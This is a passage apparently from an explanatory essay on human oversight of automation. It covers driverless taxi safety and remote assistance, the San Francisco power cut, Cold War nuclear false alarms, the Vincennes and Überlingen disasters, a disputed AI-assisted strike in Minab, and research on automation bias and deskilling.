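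| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common than with human drivers, and rear-end crashes that caused injuries were 48% less common. The figures include all crashes, regardless of fault.

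Waymo counts its own crashes from reports required by federal rules. The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

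Other weaknesses favour Waymo or could favour either side. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo beats a sober, attentive person in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death.

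An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, supports the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

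The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on which crashes a study counts. The institute couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

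Both studies measure the cars together with the people who assist them remotely. They also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as delaying an ambulance when a car stops in the road.

### What a remote assistant sees and decides

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff provide extra context when a truck requests it, for instance at an unusual road closure. Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement in more detail.

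Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car's software sends a request if more context might help, even when it could carry on alone. Another program passes the request to an available human assistant trained for that type of question. At Zoox, a driverless taxi company that Amazon owns, the assistant's screen shows what the car's sensors detect and what the car is about to do. The assistant might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around the van. The car checks this path against its current surroundings and can delay or reject it. In one video Waymo published, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before it takes the suggested route.

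The software still handles steering, braking and collision avoidance. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously, so nobody is ready to brake remotely if a child runs into the road. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

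Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants were in the United States and half in the Philippines. They usually answered a car's request within seconds, and the software resolved most requests before an assistant answered.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Using California's data, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. This is a small share of driving, which rules out the idea that hidden people constantly perceive the road for the cars.

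The assistants are also sometimes wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice, but it followed the advice in this case. Assistants also see the road only through the car's own sensors, so they cannot independently check those sensors.

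The report raises concerns about transmission delays, which for Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A tenth of a second would matter if assistants had to brake, but they don't. The wait for a free assistant caused the trouble in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

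The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the electrical substation behind the main power cut and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
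| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and cars wait longer for answers |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew and is still on hold ten minutes later |
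| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

During the day, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

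City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport. The city admits that its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and it thinks the records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

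The queue for assistants may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks failed too. Some cars may therefore have lost contact altogether. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some driverless taxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car in front has its answer too.

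Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That is mostly fair, but the software and the staffing were parts of one design, in which the fallback was for a car to stop and wait when its software was uncertain. This is usually safe for a single car, but it can block a city's streets when hundreds of cars do it on the same day.

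### Why help sized for ordinary days runs out

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy follows from a short formula:

people busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each request takes a person one minute to answer. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every two hours, which creates 500 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy about 8 people. During a power cut each car meets a puzzling junction and sends a request every five minutes, so the fleet needs 200 people to answer them.

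Judging by ordinary days, a company would need very few spare staff. When cars run into unrelated problems, their requests for help tend to be spread out over time. If requests arrive at random and 8.3 people are busy on average, more than 15 are needed only about 1% of the time. Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare staff. With ten times as many cars, about 105 people would give the same cover, rather than 150.

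This saving depends on the requests being independent. A power cut is a common cause that makes all the cars need help at once, like the shared fault that gave two meters the same wrong reading. If the company has its 15 people on duty when the power fails, and each request takes a minute to answer, they can get 15 cars moving again every minute. Each car drives for five minutes before it stops at another junction with no working traffic lights. Once the queue has built up, only 75 cars are moving at any moment and the other 925 are stopped, so each car waits about an hour for an answer.

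Hiring a few more people would hardly help, since 850 cars would still be stopped with 30 people on duty. The company would need nearly 200 assistants who are available immediately and have almost nothing to do on other days. At the invented rate of 12 requests per hour, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have needed 166 people if they had all been on the road at once, more than twice the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

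The formula also shows cheaper remedies. A company can take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. A company can also reduce the number of requests by letting the software decide more for itself, or by having one person answer a question for the whole fleet. For example, marking a district as blacked out once can replace thousands of separate confirmations.

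### What Waymo and the regulators did next

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It told the commission in January 2026 that it could now mark a region as having a power cut, so its cars have more context and send fewer requests for confirmation. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. The alert addresses Waymo's slow response to the power cut. The company knew by about 3 p.m. that its own buildings were losing power but kept offering rides for almost three more hours.

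Waymo disclosed the number of stopped cars only after some pressure. It treated the number as confidential at a commission hearing on 9 January and released it three weeks later. San Francisco then asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, rehearse them with local agencies on request, and share data on where and for how long their cars stop. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, recorded that both sides thought the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars.

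On 4 July, Waymo cars were again involved in traffic disruption. KQED reported that San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tighter rules. In August, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 California counties.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill on where remote assistants work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. These topics do not include how many assistants must be available when a whole fleet needs help. Koopman came closer to addressing this in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), where he said that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

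### What is left for people to do

Driverless taxis have greatly weakened the reasoning behind Fowler's forecast, though they have not strictly disproved it, because they still operate within limits. Software now does nearly all the work that Fowler thought required human perception, in dense traffic and with fewer injuries than human drivers cause. Passengers also seem willing to trust a program with their lives, about 51,000 times a day in California alone.

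People still resolve some unusual scenes, but it is hard to tell how much their judgment adds. Senator Markey asked the companies how often an assistant's input changes what a car does. Waymo declined to answer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its update was right to cut back the confirmations. The change made sense if assistants in San Francisco nearly always told the car to go ahead, because the confirmations then mostly added delay, but it removed a useful safeguard if they regularly kept cars out of dangerous junctions.

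The most valuable human judgment that evening was probably recognising that hundreds of separate requests had one cause, that the city's streets were filling with stopped cars, and that the service should pause. Assistants answering one car at a time were not in a good position to see this. A news report, a phone call from the city or a graph of incoming requests could have been enough, without anyone seeing a junction directly.

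This fits the engineering reading of Fowler's warning and also suggests that progress can make the remaining human role more fragile. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing to match. If the invented fleet's ordinary rate fell from 0.5 requests per hour to 0.05, one person could handle the average load, but a disturbance the software had not learned to handle could still create work for 200 people.

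## When has a person's own judgment prevented disaster, and when has it caused one?

A driverless taxi that is unsure about a junction can stop and wait for a person. Officers watching for nuclear missiles during the Cold War had much less time, because a missile could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in about thirty minutes, and one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner. On at least four occasions their equipment showed an attack that wasn't happening, and each time people decided the alarm was false. But people using good automation have also made fatal mistakes at sea and in the air.

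Three of the four alarms were American. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, collected warnings from US radars and, later, satellites. It sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and later also to the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The US Air Force began operating a large radar at Thule, Greenland, at the end of September 1960 to watch for Soviet missiles, and on 5 October the radar detected the moon.

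A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse, and the Thule radar's range was about 3,000 miles. The moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, so its echo took about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses. The computer matched the echo to one of these later pulses, so it placed the object within missile range.

According to the declassified history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, the system registered the echoes as a possible missile threat but predicted no points of impact, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The missing impact points were a good reason for doubt, because a computer can work out roughly where a real missile will land from its path. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the more alarming popular version,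 in which NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9%. Later retellings add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States even less likely. He was there for a meeting of the United Nations, but Wainstein and colleagues don't mention him in their account of the alarm.

Engineers later improved the radar's filters to remove echoes from the moon. People were needed to recognise the error the first time, but after that a program could do it.

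### A simulated attack on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation of such an attack. As a result, the false alarm had every sign of the attack for which US officers had trained, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

How the simulation reached the screens is less clear. Wright repeats the usual story that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which introduces a set of declassified documents, calls this story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

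At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and missile crews went on heightened alert.

The useful evidence that day came from outside NORAD's computers. NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that after six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed the attack either. An officer who compared the four command posts would have found them in agreement, because all four were showing the output of the same computers. Checking whether the attack looked realistic would not have exposed the error either, because it did look realistic.

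Officers also knew that relations between the two countries were fairly calm, which the warning computers did not take into account, so some people doubted the warning from the start. The same screens would probably have been more convincing the next month, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

NORAD built a separate test site to stop test data from reaching the live system again. The site cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

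### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts so they could check that their lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each command post. False numbers first appeared on 28 May, at SAC and the backup command post, but they vanished within seconds and nobody called a conference.

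*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some of the times. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

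The numbers came back at 2:31, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 long-range missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines. A little later a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts at 2:39 and ten minutes later raised it to a level that brings in senior commanders, which triggered the launch of an airborne command post in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

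*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators for the Armed Services Committee, found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason was the strongest because the satellites and one of the radars sent their data directly to every command post as well as to NORAD. SAC's officers therefore had a second screen whose data did not pass through the faulty chip.

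NORAD's own staff had no display of what their equipment was sending out, so when SAC called to ask about the missiles, they could only say that they had no sign of any.

Podvig is less impressed by the people involved. He sees no good reason to call a conference, let alone raise its level, if everybody knew within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer raised it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had by then rejected the warning more than once. He thinks that the officers gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists started from it, and that the lists had no place to record that they did not trust the screen.

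The events of 6 June, three days after the first mistake, support his view. NORAD was running the same equipment again to reproduce the error, and it succeeded. The other command posts settled the matter in about four minutes, but SAC again sent its crews to start their engines and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false numbers appeared.

### Did the people save the day?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in a real sense the whole system had worked, because its human part "correctly evaluated" the false information and prevented any irrevocable step. Defense Secretary Harold Brown likewise told President Carter to expect more false alerts and to trust "human safeguards". In 1985, however, GAO officials told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

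The two judgments are partly about different things. Starting a bomber's engines is a reaction, but the crew can turn them off again, and a nuclear attack would require many further orders. Hart and Goldwater defend the step as prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Nobody disputes that the safeguards against launching weapons held.

It is harder to say whether they would have held on a worse day. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers much more willing to believe the warning. Such a coincidence is plausible. In March 1980, eleven weeks before the alarm of 3 June, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines during troop training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. If the two events had happened on the same night, the sensors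 would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for rejecting the false ones.

Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, meant to ring the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The date is uncertain. The National Security Archive placed the incident in November 1979, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980, which fits better with the hour and with the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen. In either case, Brzezinski had no sensor of his own and relied on somebody else to check.

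### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to validate warnings from a new satellite system that watched American missile fields. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite on duty, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, which was looking for the hot gas behind a missile. As other clouds began to reflect the light, the system reported further launches. All five reports came through the same satellite.

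Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He later explained that an American attack would have begun with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, whose makers had rushed it into service. Physics Today adds a third reason, that ground radars showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence at first, because radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The satellites were meant to give about thirty minutes' warning and the radars about fifteen, so for the first quarter of an hour the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Petrov's early judgment must therefore have rested on the number of missiles and his doubts about the satellites.

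Three pieces of evidence support the account of the alarm itself. A semi-official Russian history mentions it, although it gives the month as July. Forden and colleagues' geometric analysis fits the September date. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, which is what engineers would do if reflections had caused the first one to give a false alarm.

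Petrov's thoughts are less certain, because the main evidence is what he told interviewers after the incident became public in the early 1990s. Accounts also differ on what he did. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he broke his instructions by not reporting the apparent launches to his superiors. In other accounts, he phoned them to say the alarm was false, and the computers had already passed the warning up the chain of command automatically.

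Petrov probably did not save the world alone, though he deserves credit for making the correct decision under great pressure. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and any order to act. Soviet plans at the time also seem to have called for a counterattack only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have been able to correct his mistake. He may well have believed that on the night, which makes his decision braver even though it was not the last safeguard.

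### How much an alarm is worth

Petrov's reasoning can be put into numbers with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in every thousand. An alarm is then 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. But the odds of an attack were only 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 990 brings them to about 1 to 101, or a chance of about 1%.

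Now suppose a second sensor of a different kind, such as a radar that backs up a satellite, confirms 95% of real attacks and only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms. A confirmation then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 95. A second look through the first sensor adds far less evidence, because a cloud that reflects sunlight into the sensor is usually still doing so a few seconds later. If the second look repeats the alarm in every real attack and in 99% of false alarms, it multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01.

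The table counts what would happen over 100 million such days.

| Evidence | Days with an attack | Days without one | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| First sensor raises the alarm | 990 | 99,999 | 0.98% |
| First sensor repeats it on a second look | 990 | 98,999 | 0.99% |
| Independent sensor agrees with the alarm | 941 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Independent sensor does not agree | 50 | 98,999 | 0.05% |

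Four more readings from the first sensor, like the four further launches reported in Petrov's bunker, would raise the chance only to 1.02%. A program that mistakenly treated a second reading as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 990 again and get 91%. A computer can do this arithmetic easily, but it is hard to know which pieces of evidence share a cause, and in 1983 the software's designers had not expected the clouds.

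The other number that is hard to estimate is the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. If a crisis raises that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the first alarm alone means a 50% chance of attack, and a second, independent sensor that agrees raises it to 99%, even though the sensors' accuracy hasn't changed. Knowledge of politics is therefore powerful evidence, but it is also dangerous, because an officer who overestimates the tension will believe a false alarm. Nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear war, so two sensible people can disagree about it by a factor of ten.

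Because an attack was unlikely to begin with, the officers' record is also less impressive than it looks. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might threaten North America, about one every four days, and none of the detections was an attack. Someone who rejected every warning without looking would have been right every time. The record therefore shows that the officers didn't overreact, but not that they would have recognised a real attack. The senators worried about this too, and asked whether the confused command posts of 3 June could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

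### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on its regular route to Dubai. The plane left from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that airliners and fighters shared. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

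The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily, at an airliner's speed, and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported a fighter descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One had also reported a military code. He had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground after Flight 655 had moved away.

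Once somebody had called the aircraft an Iranian F-14, others in the dark and noisy control room interpreted what they saw and heard accordingly. The crew expected an attack and unconsciously misread the data to fit, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment." The equipment made the mistake easier to make because its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator under fire had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display.

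The captain had some evidence that the aircraft was not hostile. One of his officers warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, had judged it no threat. But the aircraft was getting closer and did not answer radio warnings, and everybody in the room could remember that a year earlier the USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors.

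In this case the machine had an accurate model of events while the people had a false one, the reverse of Fowler's picture. A simple program could have compared the word "descending" with the recorded altitudes and flagged the contradiction.

### Überlingen: one crew follows the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on converging courses at 36,000 feet above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich responsible for both planes was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled part of the conflict warning system and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and repeatedly tried to phone him, but could not get through.

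Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control. The units in two aircraft exchange signals and, if a collision threatens, issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb, and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands. All 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren.

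The controller's instruction was reasonable on its own. If both crews had followed him, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level, and the planes would have missed each other. They would also have missed if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, much as the two voltage controllers in the earlier example did harm only together. The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, because the system sent no message to the ground, and he did not take in the Boeing crew's late report that they were descending.

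The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own documents gave great weight to the controller. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Regulators decided in advance that TCAS should take priority over the controller in this narrow task because it has more recent data and there is no time to discuss the conflict.

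### Minab: approval without a view of the target

A more recent case concerns people who approve a machine's proposals faster than they can check them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

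Why it happened is still in dispute. Press reports that cite US officials put the blame on out-of-date intelligence, warnings that people ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is any evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India (September 2026) in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any, as The Next Web (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

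A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long before. But if the reports that the intelligence was old are correct, more time at the same screen would not have helped, because the file itself was outdated. The reviewer needed a recent image, or word from someone who knew what the building was now, and either would have been just as useful to a program.

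Palantir's denial is also partly compatible with the press reports. Software can process an old record without malfunctioning, just as FirstEnergy's screens in 2003 could display a line correctly while the operators missed the emergency. Only the Pentagon's findings, or documents from a court or Congress, are likely to settle who had seen which warning.

### Evidence, time, context and permission to wait

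The people in these cases were all trained, and most were trying hard to avoid a disaster. The good decisions differed from the bad ones mainly in their circumstances.

Independent evidence made the largest difference. In 1979 NORAD could phone the radar sites, and in 1980 SAC's officers had a second screen with data straight from the sensors. The controller in Zurich could not receive the call from Karlsruhe. The captain of the Vincennes could have used the opinion from the other ship as independent evidence, and the data recorded on his own ship would have been enough. Evidence therefore has to reach the person who decides, in a form that person can take in during an emergency.

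A few extra minutes can help when people use them to get new evidence, but they do not guarantee a better decision. The 1979 alarm took about six minutes to resolve. The crew of the Vincennes had roughly as long, but used the time to repeat and strengthen a first mistake. At Überlingen, there was too little time either to get new evidence or to reinforce a mistake.

Firm expectations about an enemy can also either help or mislead. They are useful as long as they are specific enough for the evidence to contradict them. Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and he noticed that the evidence did not match it. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and stopped noticing evidence against it.

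Permission to wait is the easiest condition for organisations to provide, but they often don't. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. In the BBC's version, Petrov had to break his instructions to use his judgment, and he recalled that investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat. An organisation that relies on officers to break their instructions has not arranged for oversight, and it will not always have someone like Petrov on duty.

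Waiting is also easier when officers can do something harmless in the meantime. SAC could start its bombers' engines and shut them down again, so its officers could protect the bombers before they were sure of an attack. The captain of the Vincennes used radio warnings, but after that he could only choose whether to fire. Podvig considers it vital to keep a human in the loop, but he puts more weight on the design of the whole command system and the assumptions behind it. An officer whose procedures assume that an attack may come at any minute will tend to see one, so Podvig's view is a useful warning for governments that now promise human control of nuclear weapons.

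NORAD's repairs after 1980 followed the same logic. It removed the spaces for missiles from its line-checking message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. In the first days, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so that a person could override a false computer warning at once. SAC began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending anybody to the bombers.

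## How well do people notice that automation is wrong?

The duty officers of June 1980 had unusually good clues that the attack warning was false. Most faults are harder to notice, and people who supervise good automation see thousands of correct results for every wrong one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can worsen the problems its designers hoped to remove. Designers who think operators are slow and unreliable automate everything they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

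Taking over needs more skill than ordinary operation, because a process that its automatic controls can't handle is usually behaving abnormally. But operators get that skill from practice, and the automation now does the work that used to provide it. Monitoring is hard because companies install computers to decide faster and consider more factors than people can, so nobody can check the computer's steps as it works. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and asked how human judgment that was too poor to make the decision could tell when the computer's decision is wrong.

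The obvious remedies still depend on people paying attention. An alarm can detect faults, but someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Managers can make operators write down readings every hour, but people can copy a number without taking it in. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice.

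Her word "impossible" is too strong for some kinds of supervision. It applies when a person has the same information as the computer and less time to use it, but not when a repair crew has just told the operator something that isn't in the computer's data.

### Attention, trust, context and skill

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in regular steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge cites this work to support the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers clearly got worse, though they still caught about three-quarters of the double steps in the second half-hour. But they had a double step to find every few minutes,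 while a grid operator may wait years for a particular fault.

People can also see a wrong result and accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. It leads people to overlook problems that the machine has not flagged, and to act on bad advice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55%, even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the problem. It is often sensible for a busy person to follow an aid that is right 99% of the time, but they have no easy way to tell when it is wrong.

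A third difficulty is that operators need to know what has been going on. They keep predictions and plans in their heads, such as that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and a pump must stop before then. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, which researchers call situation awareness. Someone who takes over when an alarm sounds has to act without it. NASA slides link part of the loss of awareness to memory, because people keep better track of actions they have chosen themselves.

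Operators also lose skill without practice. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. When the process swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was too large.

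Some of the best recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

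### The experiment with steady automation

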